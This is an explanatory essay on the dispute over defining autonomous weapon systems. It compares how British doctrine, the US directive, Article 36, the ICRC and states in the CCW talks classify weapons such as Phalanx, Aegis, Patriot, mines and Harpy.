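# What counts as an autonomous weapon system: the dispute over the definition

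## Weapons that already fire without a human trigger, and why the definition matters

An autonomous weapon system (AWS), as the term is most widely used, is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. To "select and engage" a target is to choose it and use force against it. Governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups have argued since about 2012 over whether to ban or restrict such weapons, and much of the argument is about which weapons the term covers.

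The common claim that autonomous weapons already exist is true on some definitions and false on others. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, states that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "are not new", citing the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, and munitions like the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", although he discussed Patriot at length and classed the Harpy as fully autonomous. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, from the US research organisation CNA, takes a position between the two, stating that Aegis and Phalanx "share some characteristics with AWS". These writers do not disagree about what the machines do.

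The main forum for agreeing on a definition is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. The parties held informal expert meetings on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed the subject since 2017. Decisions require consensus, so one military power that sees a threat to its arsenal can block a definition that every other state supports. The GGE did not agree on a working description of LAWS until September 2026.

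### How the standard examples work

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, on USS Coral Sea. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun can carry out the whole sequence autonomously, from searching for a threat to firing and checking whether it destroyed the target. At its full rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, it would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds.

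People make most of the decisions before the weapon fires. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of a meeting with experts and officials from 20 states, describes the usual pattern for guns of this type. People activate the weapon, its radar detects an incoming projectile, and a computer estimates the trajectory and opens fire. Operators supervise and "may be able to" switch the weapon off after a malfunction or a mistaken attack. C-RAM, a land-based relative of Phalanx, receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and its computer uses them to work out the zones in which it will fire. A commander decides when to activate it and can deactivate it at any time. When asked whether the speed of such systems leaves a person time to intervene, a speaker at the meeting replied that C-RAM operated for limited periods. That limits the harm a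 fault can do, but it does not give anyone more time to judge a particular shot.

Aegis is a ship's entire combat system, linking radar, computers and missiles. It was first deployed in 1983 aboard USS Ticonderoga (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*). The radar automatically detects and tracks objects, more than 100 at once according to the U.S. Navy. The Command and Decision computer merges data from different sensors into one track for each object, and a weapon control computer calculates the point of interception.

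Whether a person or the computer fires depends on the mode. Scharre's book *Army of None* describes a crew demonstrating four modes against simulated targets. In Manual, the sailors worked out the firing solution step by step and one of them pressed the button, all in under a minute. In Semi-Auto, the computer did part of the calculation and cut the time by more than half. The third mode, Auto SM, still required an order to fire. In the last, Auto-Special, the computer targeted the track and launched within a few seconds without an order. Even then, an officer had a hand on a key. No voltage reaches the weapons while the key is at red, and the officer turned it to green only for the shot. The crew also showed that they could destroy their own missile in flight.

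The crew exercises much of its control over Aegis through "doctrine", the engagement parameters it programs in advance. When a ship arrives in a new area, the crew runs the doctrine for a while with the weapons off to see how the rules respond to local conditions. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, a director at the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says that Aegis "theoretically could operate fully autonomously" and that the choice rests with the crew. He describes the crew's role in fast engagements as "command by negation", meaning the system proceeds unless somebody objects. Whether Aegis is an autonomous weapon therefore depends on the mode it is in.

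Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, reached its first units in January 1984. *Patriot Wars*, by the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017), draws on more than 35 years of work with the system. The radar detects and classifies an object, and people add outside information and context. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile after launch.

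The Army at first told its Patriot units not to use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles for which the Army would accept very high risks of error. Hawley's early studies found that logic too brittle for skies with ordinary aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, because those engagements were too fast and too complex for a person to take part in directly. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* gives a similar reason for the autonomous modes on Patriot and Aegis, which is that a salvo of missiles can arrive too fast for people to react.

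During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 24 March, according to Scharre, a battery in semi-automatic mode misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The operator accepted the identification and authorised the shot, which killed the crew. Commanders then had their launchers kept on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

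Mines are much older, in use since at least the nineteenth century, and they leave people the least control after activation. Someone chooses the type of mine and where and when to lay it. A simple mine then responds to a single stimulus, such as pressure or contact. Some mines are more complex. The American Mk 60 CAPTOR, now out of service, was tethered to the seabed, compared what it detected with stored signatures of submarines, and launched a torpedo when it found a match. A speaker told the ICRC meeting that crews cannot communicate with such mines after laying them, so nobody can call off an attack. Some shut down after a set number of weeks, and others stay live until the battery fails. Even so, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, the directive that sets American policy on autonomous weapons, excludes mines by name.

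### What a definition can turn on

A mine has hardly any computing power compared with Aegis, but it has no supervisor, whereas Aegis has an officer with a key. Which is more autonomous depends on the definition, because the rival definitions are based on different properties.

One way to define an autonomous weapon is by the functions it performs. Many weapons steer themselves, and few people object to that, so the ICRC looks only at what it calls the critical functions, selecting and attacking targets. But the word "select" is ambiguous. Interviewed by Conn (2016) for *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, the researcher Heather Roff asked whether the US definition means "detect" or "select". Sentry Tech, an Israeli gun post, has sensors that detect and identify people, and it then alerts a distant operator who decides whether to shoot. It performs one of the two critical functions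 if detecting a target counts as selecting it, but neither if selecting means deciding whom to attack. Phalanx qualifies under either reading because it performs every step itself.

Everyday speech confuses a weapon's sophistication with its independence from human control. People tend to call simple devices automatic, complex ones autonomous, and those in between automated. Scharre puts mines in the automatic group, along with toasters, but notes that no clear boundaries separate the groups. He also points out that complexity is independent of human control, because a very simple device can run with no supervision at all. All three speakers on this subject at the ICRC meeting agreed that no clear line divides automated from autonomous weapons. Any definition that requires intelligence or learning would therefore need states to agree on a threshold that engineers cannot locate. The lack of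 a clear line also means that a state that wants its own systems left out can always describe them as highly automated.

Phalanx and C-RAM shoot at objects, and one participant at the meeting held that such weapons are not "lethal" and so fall outside the discussion of LAWS. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues that lethality depends mostly on how people use a weapon, and that a system aimed purely at objects can kill when the object has a crew. Two incidents support this. Patriot was aiming at missiles in 2003 when it killed the airmen. In 1988 the Aegis warship USS Vincennes fired on what its captain took for an Iranian fighter and killed all 290 people aboard an airliner. The distinction between people and objects still has some value, because a machine can recognise an incoming missile far more reliably than it can tell a soldier from a civilian.

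Most of the debate has settled on the human's role as the defining property. In a semi-autonomous system, the machine waits for a person's approval, and the person is "in the loop". In an operator-supervised system, the machine carries on unless the person halts it, and the person is "on the loop". When nobody can intervene in time, the person is "out of the loop". The Patriot cases show how poorly these labels can describe events. The Tornado's crew died with a human in the loop who had learned to trust the computer. The F/A-18 was lost after a human took an action that was never meant as a decision to fire. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A definition based only on whether an operator has a veto would miss this.

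That worry motivates the call for "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep substantive control over individual attacks. It sets a standard for how people use weapons and does not describe a type of machine. The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase. The group is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An "Article 36 review" is a government's legal check on a weapon and is unrelated to the campaign group.

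### Defining a class and banning it

A definition in an arms control treaty can cover only the weapons the treaty bans, so that any weapon that meets it becomes illegal. Or it can cover a wider class of weapons, with separate rules that determine which are banned, which are restricted and which remain unrestricted. The same wording can serve either purpose, so delegates with different purposes in mind will read it very differently.

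A treaty that defined AWS as any weapon able to select and attack targets without human intervention, and banned them all, would prohibit Phalanx, the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, and the systems on armoured vehicles that shoot down incoming rockets. Defense One (2015) reported that at least 30 countries had deployed defences with human-supervised autonomous modes to protect ships, bases and civilian populations. Read strictly, the definition would also cover older weapons that home on a target by themselves after release. CNAS (2021), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts a radar-guided glide bomb of 1945 among the early examples and says the United States has used autonomous functions for eight decades. Such a ban has no prospects under the consensus rule, because states would have to give up their missile defences to address a different concern.

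A narrow definition can have the opposite problem and cover no existing weapon. Until recently, British doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon in service could do that, so the UK could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood object that a definition should not be designed to guarantee that nothing meets it. They make a related point about the scholars Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, which covers only machines that change their own internal states and may also rewrite their own rules. Lundgren and Wood think no state could lawfully field such an unpredictable weapon anyway, in which case a ban would largely repeat existing law. The ban might still help block future weapons, but it would not apply to any of the systems described above.

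The definition used to examine weapons should be kept separate from the one used to regulate them. The ICRC told its 2016 meeting that its broad definition was not a proposal for a prohibition. It was broad so that states could examine weapons already in service, including those that raise no particular legal problem, and ask what makes them acceptable. In its background paper, the ICRC answered that many existing systems defend rather than attack, target objects rather than people, work in simple and predictable surroundings, or run autonomously only for short periods, and that some have an operator watching. Some participants still found the definition too broad for regulation, and one said that states would need a narrower one before they could agree on rules.

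That objection has force if the definition alone determines what is banned. It is much weaker if a separate clause sets the ban, though states would then have to argue over that clause instead. Sentry guns show why its wording would matter. According to the ICRC's paper, existing models appear to select human targets by themselves but need remote authorisation to fire, and a software change could remove that step. The gun would look the same afterwards. A rule that exempted weapons already in service by name would allow the modified gun, whereas a rule about human targets or human approval could prohibit it while still allowing ships to use Phalanx.

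## Four definitions, 2011 to 2017

Between 2011 and 2016, two governments, the campaign group Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) each defined autonomous weapons or control over them. The British military wanted a common vocabulary for people who work with drones. The Pentagon wanted to decide which weapons need approval from senior officials. Article 36 wanted a limit that states could write into a treaty, and the ICRC wanted to study weapons already in service. Much of the later dispute comes from using one of these definitions for a purpose it was not written for.

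### British doctrine: understanding intent

The earliest definition is in the Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a doctrine note meant to provoke debate as well as settle terms. Manufacturers were calling some aircraft autonomous when the military considered them automated, so the note defined both words. An automated system follows a predefined set of rules, and anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It perceives its surroundings, chooses among several courses of action and does not depend on human oversight, although a person may still be supervising. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

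The note then set a stricter standard, under which autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and understand a situation as well as a human does. No unmanned aircraft in service or in development met that standard. The ministry expected companies to sell increasingly complex machines as autonomous, but it would keep calling them automated as long as they followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

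The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) repeated the definition almost word for word. In it, the ministry advised readers to take care with the two terms because British policy on autonomous weapons, and Britain's reading of international law, by then depended on them. The same chapter contains the pledge that Britain neither had nor planned such weapons, and adds that they might never exist. Lieutenant Colonel John Stroud-Turp of the ministry had given the same pledge at the ICRC's 2016 meeting, where he used Phalanx as his example of an automated system. He granted that a few defensive systems could run in "highly automated mode", but said that a person always set the parameters.

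Critics thought the pledge required Britain to give up nothing. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* calls the definition "narrow and futuristic" and warns that it leaves Britain free to develop weapons in which computers repeatedly choose targets. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared twelve official definitions and judged the British threshold "atypically high". They also point out that Britain's definition depended on what the machine understands, rather than on whether a human intervenes, as its partners' definitions did.

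The distinction matters, because a machine that really worked out for itself what its commander wanted would raise questions about responsibility that Phalanx does not. But a weapon that recognises targets through machine learning fits neither British definition well. It does not understand anyone's intent, and its makers cannot state in advance the rules by which it will classify the next object. Even when the rules are fixed, a crew may not foresee the result, as happened when Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

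### The US directive: selecting and engaging

A U.S. Department of Defense directive issued on 21 November 2012 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has activated it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The definition does not require the system to understand anything. The directive's purpose was to set policy and to reduce the risk of failures that lead a weapon to attack unintended targets.

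The glossary defines "target selection" as determining that a weapon should engage a particular target or a specific group of targets, so finding and tracking an object is not enough. This partly answers Heather Roff's question about whether "select" means more than "detect", but the glossary does not explain what it takes for a machine to determine anything. It also has no entry for "engage", although the directive applies to both lethal and non-lethal force.

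Two further categories depend on the operator's role. One is operator-supervised systems, which the 2012 text calls "human-supervised". These count as a kind of autonomous weapon, so a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator can veto its actions.

A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else, including finding and identifying possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and steering the munition. The category also includes homing missiles that lock on after launch, though their classification depends as much on tactics as on technology. The crew has to fire so that the chosen targets are probably the only ones in view when the missile's seeker switches on. If a crew fired the same missile into a stretch of sea hoping it would find a target, the missile would be selecting the target itself.

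These categories determine who must approve a weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary procedures. So do operator-supervised weapons used for local defence of a manned base, vehicle, ship or aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they do not select humans as targets. Such attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to deal with one at a time, and the clause closely fits Phalanx and Patriot. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming, also go through the ordinary procedures. Anything else needs the consent of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the conditions of that review, except for the legal review. The directive does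 not prohibit autonomous weapons as a class.

The Pentagon's policy does not cover mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser, or cyber weapons. The section on applicability excludes mines without saying that they are not autonomous, and the glossary does not mention them.

The directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also missing from the glossary. It appears in the first rule of the policy section, which requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment over the use of force. The phrase makes sense in a rule, because it sets a condition that a weapon can meet or fail, but it would cause problems in the definition. If autonomous weapons were defined as those that allow appropriate judgment, a weapon that failed the test would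 no longer count as autonomous and would fall outside the directive. If they were defined as those that do not allow it, no autonomous weapon could comply with the rule.

The directive doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate, but it does set some supporting requirements. Forces must test the weapons under realistic conditions and train their crews, and the controls must be easy to understand. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time its commander intended must stop or request further human input.

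### Article 36: control over individual attacks

From 2013, Article 36 focused on the human role, calling for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Richard Moyes of the group explained the reasoning at the ICRC's 2016 meeting. Moyes argued that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, but that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates a target, without any real awareness of the situation, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. The group uses "meaningful" to describe the minimum level of control it considers necessary.

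Moyes named four elements of such control:

- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to the people who use it.
- Those people need accurate information about the result they want, about what the weapon will treat as a target, and about the place where it will operate.
- Somebody must make a timely judgement to use the weapon, and must be able to intervene if it will run for long.
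- There must be a structure of accountability, which covers those who build the weapon and supply the information as well as the commander.

In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that searches a larger area for longer is less predictable, and the person who launched it has less control over it.

The words "individual attacks" come from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. IHL requires the people who plan an attack to verify the objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack in certain circumstances. Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would broaden the meaning of "an attack" until one legal judgement, made at the start, covered everything a machine did across a wide area over a long period.

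The usual objection is that "meaningful" is vague. Wyatt notes in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* that nobody has agreed on the term's limits, despite its prominence in the campaign for a ban. Moyes replied that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are equally vague until states spell out what they require. That is a fair answer to the Americans, whose own adjective is no clearer, but it does not supply a standard. In Moyes's own example, a commander who knows a small, bounded area may reasonably send a weapon against a group of fighting vehicles there. If the vehicles are scattered over a larger area that the commander knows less well, at some point the commander's judgement becomes too weak to count as meaningful. Moyes conceded that neither existing law nor his list of elements settles where that point lies.

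A second objection is that a standard for use cannot mark out a class of weapons, because the same gun might pass the test on an empty sea and fail it beside a busy airport. Moyes had always presented the phrase as a way to structure the debate, but he was willing to base a definition on it, and proposed that the CCW treat LAWS as weapons "operating with elements of autonomy and without the necessary forms of human control". States would then discuss what control is necessary, as Article 36 wanted. The drawback is that the definition covers only weapons already judged to lack the necessary control. Any government could say that its own weapons have that control and are therefore not LAWS, much as Britain could say that its weapons do not understand intent.

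### The Red Cross: critical functions

The ICRC held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in March 2014 and its second two years later. Its working definition at the second was "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. In brackets, the ICRC explained that selecting may involve searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and that attacking includes neutralising, damaging or destroying a target.

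This definition is close to the American wording, but the ICRC made no exception for mines. It also set aside the distinction between "highly automated" and "fully autonomous" weapons. In its view, every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself raises the same questions: whether it can do so within IHL, who is responsible for a violation, and whether it is ethically acceptable to let it do so.

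The discussion of Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks, shows what the ICRC hoped to learn from weapons already in service. Trophy's radar detects an incoming rocket, and the system fires a burst of small metal balls if its computer calculates that the rocket will hit the vehicle. Crews normally leave it on for a whole journey. One participant asked what would happen if an army mounted Trophy on an unmanned vehicle and lost the communication link. The speaker answered that nobody should use it where communications were unreliable, and that an operator who let it run anyway would be accountable. The machine is the same in both situations, so whether it is acceptable must depend partly on how people use it. The British definition would have excluded Trophy, so the discussion would not have reached this point.

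The breadth of the ICRC's definition makes it less precise. Hayir, in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy*, finds the wording vague and argues that a function should count as critical because of its relevance to IHL. The ICRC also explains "select" with a list of different activities, but doesn't indicate whether a weapon must perform all of them or only some.

### Five weapons under four definitions

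The British official and the ICRC classified some of these weapons by name. The other entries follow from the wording of each approach, and a few are debatable.

| Weapon | UK doctrine | US directive | Meaningful human control | Critical functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Automated | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Probably present, if the crew understands and watches it | Autonomous |
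| Patriot | Automated | Autonomous in automatic mode, semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode | Depends on the crew; doubtful in the 2003 incidents | Autonomous in automatic mode |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Automated | Outside the directive | Weak, and weaker the longer the mine stays live | Autonomous on a broad reading |
| Harpy | Automated | Autonomous on the usual reading | Disputed; depends on area, time and intelligence | Autonomous |
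| Remotely piloted drone | Partly automated | Semi-autonomous at most | Usually present | Not autonomous |

The British column is accurate, because none of the five systems understands anything. But it barely distinguishes a drone with a pilot from a munition that nobody can call back, so it is little help in deciding which systems need a rule. The British and the Americans agree that people set the parameters for Phalanx and the gun then fires by itself. The Americans call that autonomy and permit it for defending a ship, while the British avoided the word.

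The US and ICRC definitions both use the word "can", which makes Patriot hard to classify. Strictly, a Patriot battery can select and engage targets even while its crew is running it in semi-automatic mode, because the automatic mode is available. The table classifies weapons by the mode in use, which is also closer to the directive's approval rules, since those depend on how people intend to use a weapon. On that basis, the battery that killed the Tornado's crew was not acting as an autonomous weapon, because an operator authorised the shot. Only Article 36's test identifies the problem in that case, which was that a person approved what the computer had told him.

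The definitions also differ on mines, but for other reasons. Lundgren and Wood count landmines among the weapons that the US and ICRC wordings cover. That is a natural reading, since a mine attacks whatever sets it off without human intervention. But the ICRC's background paper describes autonomous weapons as using sensors and computer programming to select targets, and a simple pressure mine has no program. A mine that compares a passing object with a stored signature fits that description much more clearly. For Article 36 the mechanism hardly matters, because what a soldier knows about a road when laying any mine becomes less accurate each day the mine stays there.

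Harpy is the hardest case because people choose the type of target in advance. The crew programs the area, and the munition searches it for radar signals that match its stored signatures. Merel Ekelhof, then a researcher at VU University Amsterdam, told the ICRC's 2016 meeting that humans can no longer intervene once the weapon is active. When Harpy hits a radar, it is unclear whether the crew or the munition selected that target.

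One answer is that the crew selected the target when it decided to attack hostile radars in that area, and that Harpy merely found one. Roff's talk at the same meeting lends this some support. She suggested that current weapons may be doing something closer to "detection" than selection, because they fire only at objects that match a library. Even so, she counted weapons that find, match and fire on a target by themselves as autonomous in these functions. She also said that a commander who chooses only the battlespace cannot know which targets in it the weapons will destroy.

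That observation points to the other answer, which is that Harpy selected the radar. The crew knew what kind of radar it wanted to hit, but did not need to know which one it would be or whether any would be switched on. In the US glossary, selection concerns an individual target or a specific group, and the matching radars that happen to transmit are hardly a specific group. By contrast, when a crew fires a homing missile at a ship it already knows about, the crew selects the target. An official could still argue that the radars of one known air defence unit do form a specific group.

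The second answer is better because people also set the criteria for Phalanx and CAPTOR beforehand. If setting the criteria counted as selecting the target, these weapons would select nothing, and the directive's permission for operator-supervised weapons "to select and engage targets" in local defence would apply to nothing. A 2017 Dutch definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, makes this explicit by describing a weapon that "selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria". It also requires that humans be unable to stop the attack once it has begun, so it covers Harpy but not a Phalanx whose crew can switch it off.

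Ekelhof argued that people control Harpy even if it selects its own target. In NATO's six-phase targeting process, commanders set objectives, develop and check targets, and match weapons to them before anyone launches a Harpy in the fifth phase. They can also limit the area and the time in which it operates. Moyes wanted a person to make a legal judgement about a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. The two positions are much the same when the intelligence is fresh, the area is small and the flight is short. They differ more as the flight gets longer, because civilians may move into the area and the commander's plans may change. The US directive would in any case require the senior officials to approve a weapon like Harpy, since it neither defends a manned base nor operates under supervision.

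The remotely piloted drone is the one weapon that all four definitions can classify the same way, as not autonomous, provided that its operator chooses the target with some understanding of the situation and decides to fire. It may take off, land and follow a route by itself, but the ICRC does not count those as critical functions and the British call them automated. The definitions would no longer classify the aircraft the same way if it began choosing targets after losing contact with its operator. The U.S. Department of Defense anticipated this in 2012 by requiring that, when communications fail, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms engage only targets that an authorised operator has already selected.

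## The Geneva talks divide over existing weapons, 2014 to 2023

When the parties to the CCW first met informally on LAWS in 2014, many delegations thought it was too early to write a definition, but they named the ability to select and engage a target without human intervention as a likely part of one. The argument was much the same in 2017, the GGE's first year, according to key passages from the records of the talks that Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce. Delegations disagreed about whether a definition should cover systems already deployed, whether it should treat defensive weapons differently, and whether to start writing one at all.

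In April 2018 the GGE's chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, asked states which characteristics mattered to them. According to the *Chair's summary of the discussion* (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2018), some delegations said that existing weapons were not the subject of the talks, and others said that the systems in question already existed. Delegates discussed whether the GGE's mandate covered close-in weapons that engage incoming targets by themselves within set parameters, a description that fits Phalanx. They also heard a presentation on a defence against rockets, artillery and mortars, which was meant to show that autonomy can serve a military purpose and still comply with IHL.

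The summary records a feeling that the GGE could return later to lethality, the "stop button", self-learning and whether LAWS already exist. Deferring these questions let delegates discuss human control, on which they largely agreed. But whether Phalanx, Patriot or a mine counted as LAWS depended on the answers, so two governments could both endorse human control while thinking of different weapons.

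### The case for leaving existing weapons out

The Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) makes the fullest argument for excluding existing weapons. Russia wanted the talks to cover only future systems with "advanced" artificial intelligence, mainly because, it argued, highly automated weapons already perform some tasks better than people do and select targets well enough to comply with IHL. Russia also objected to defining LAWS by the functions of identifying a target and ordering the shot, an approach close to the ICRC's. It argued that such a definition would include weapons already in service and imply that people should take those functions back from machines. In any case, Russia argued, people set these functions through the algorithms they write.

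The first argument is a reason to permit existing weapons, and a state could accept it while still calling them autonomous. The last argument would apply equally to any future weapon, because people will write its algorithms too. Russia's own military definition doesn't support its case either. The Russian defence ministry defines an autonomous weapons system as any unmanned equipment, other than a munition, that performs military tasks autonomously, by remote control or by a mix of the two. Read literally, that includes a remotely piloted drone, which is not autonomous under any of the definitions from 2011 to 2017. It excludes mines and Harpy, which is a munition.

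Other governments wanted similar exclusions for narrower reasons. Greece wanted to exclude defensive weapons such as missile interceptors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*. Norway said in 2017 that "fully autonomous weapons" did not include highly automatic systems already in use, because those operate within tight limits of space and time. This test can be applied to existing weapons. Phalanx passes easily, but a mine may remain live for years, even though it stays in one place, and Harpy searches a wide area.

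France and Germany reached the same result by defining autonomous weapons as those that operate without any human involvement. France's 2016 definition required a weapon to have no link of any kind with the chain of command, and France added that no such weapon existed. Germany's 2020 definition covered weapons that "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment". A person decides whether to deploy each weapon now in service, so probably none of them would qualify.

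### Broad definitions, and the American case for having none

Switzerland defined the class even more broadly than the ICRC did. Its definition covers any weapon that can wholly or partly replace a person in tasks that IHL regulates when force is used. Because partial replacement is enough, the definition would probably include Patriot even in semi-automatic mode, where the computer identifies the object and the operator only approves the shot.

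The United States also used a broad definition at home but opposed adopting any definition in Geneva, for reasons it gave in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017). States usually write a legal definition to fix the scope of a particular rule. The CCW's protocol on mines, for instance, defines a "remotely-delivered mine" because it places special restrictions on such mines. No comparable rule on LAWS existed, and the Americans said that drafting a definition with a ban in mind would turn the talks into a negotiation over which weapons to cover. They preferred a general list of characteristics that did not settle which weapons counted as LAWS.

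The paper also argues against defining LAWS by the machine's sophistication. The law of war does not distinguish solid-fuel rockets from liquid-fuel ones, and in the American view it should not distinguish weapons by type of algorithm either. The important things are how people use the weapon and what they expect it to do. This is a sound objection to the British and French wordings. The Americans offered their own directive's definitions as an alternative, noting that officials had considered existing weapons when writing them.

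The American position is consistent. The Pentagon loses little by calling Phalanx autonomous when the label only determines who must approve a weapon, but it could lose a great deal under a treaty that banned autonomous weapons. Yet other states could hardly judge whether a new rule was needed without some idea of what it would apply to.

By 2019 the GGE had agreed that the role of autonomous functions in identifying, selecting or engaging a target was among the "essential characteristics" of the systems it was discussing. It also listed other potential characteristics, such as self-adaptation and the ability to redefine goals. The targeting characteristic would fit many weapons in service, but the others would fit very few, so each camp could find its own definition in the text.

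### China's five characteristics

In April 2018 China submitted a position paper stating that LAWS should have at least five basic characteristics:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control during "the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
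- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns by interacting with its environment and expands its capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

Applied together to the weapons already described, they exclude every one.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control during the task | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves in use |
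|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Yes | No, a crew supervises | No | No | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Yes | No, a crew supervises | No | No | No |
| Simple mine | Yes | Yes, after laying | Yes | Yes | No |
| CAPTOR | Yes | Yes, after laying | Yes | No, it matches submarine signatures | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No, it matches radar signals | No |

The simple mine comes closest, meeting four of the five criteria, although it is the least sophisticated weapon in the table. Adding machine learning would not be enough to meet the last criterion, because a weapon trained to recognise tanks does not learn from its environment in use if its makers freeze the software before deployment. A weapon that met all five would be useless to most commanders, since it would attack anything, could not be recalled and might change its own purpose. IHL already forbids indiscriminate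 attacks, so banning such weapons would add little to existing law.

A few days after submitting the paper, China's delegation said it wanted a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reports that the proposed ban covered only their use. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania points out that any weapon with a shutdown device, some human involvement or the ability to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones would fall outside the definition. She contrasts it with a 2011 Chinese military dictionary, which defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Harpy might meet that description, depending on what counts as AI. The text of China's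 definition is plainly narrow, and Kania suggests that China may have wanted to put pressure on democratic militaries while keeping its own options open.

### Banning part of the class and regulating the rest

From about 2018, support grew for what diplomats call the two-tier approach, in which a treaty would define autonomous weapons broadly, prohibit some and regulate the others. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic proposed two prohibitions. One would cover weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and the other would cover autonomous weapons that target people. All other autonomous weapons would have to remain under meaningful human control. By early 2023, Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries that wanted a treaty combining prohibitions and restrictions.

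This removes most of the problem with missile defences. A government could admit that Phalanx is an autonomous weapon without admitting that it is illegal, because Phalanx fires at objects and a crew watches it.

Harpy remains difficult because it targets equipment, so its legality would depend on whether choosing the area and the type of radar beforehand counts as meaningful human control, and states had not agreed on that. The ban on targeting people also needs more detail, since Patriot can be aimed at a piloted aircraft. Mines would need either an express exclusion or their own rule. The two-tier approach therefore moves the argument from the definition to the prohibitions, but it also greatly reduces the number of existing weapons in dispute.

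China adopted a version of the idea in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" systems and regulate "acceptable" ones. It described unacceptable systems by almost the same five characteristics, and it defined acceptable systems as those that are always under human control and that people can suspend at any time. Harpy fits neither category. It is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it after launch, but it also lacks the characteristics of an unacceptable system, because it does not evolve or kill indiscriminately. The prohibition would therefore still apply to no weapon in service. Regulation would be largely voluntary, because China left each country to decide how to regulate its acceptable weapons.

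### Britain drops "higher-level intent"

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticised the British government's definition, which required a machine to understand "higher-level intent and direction". The committee called it "clearly out of step" with other governments' definitions and asked for a change within eight months. It also thought the wording "hamstrings attempts to arrive at an internationally agreed definition", according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*.

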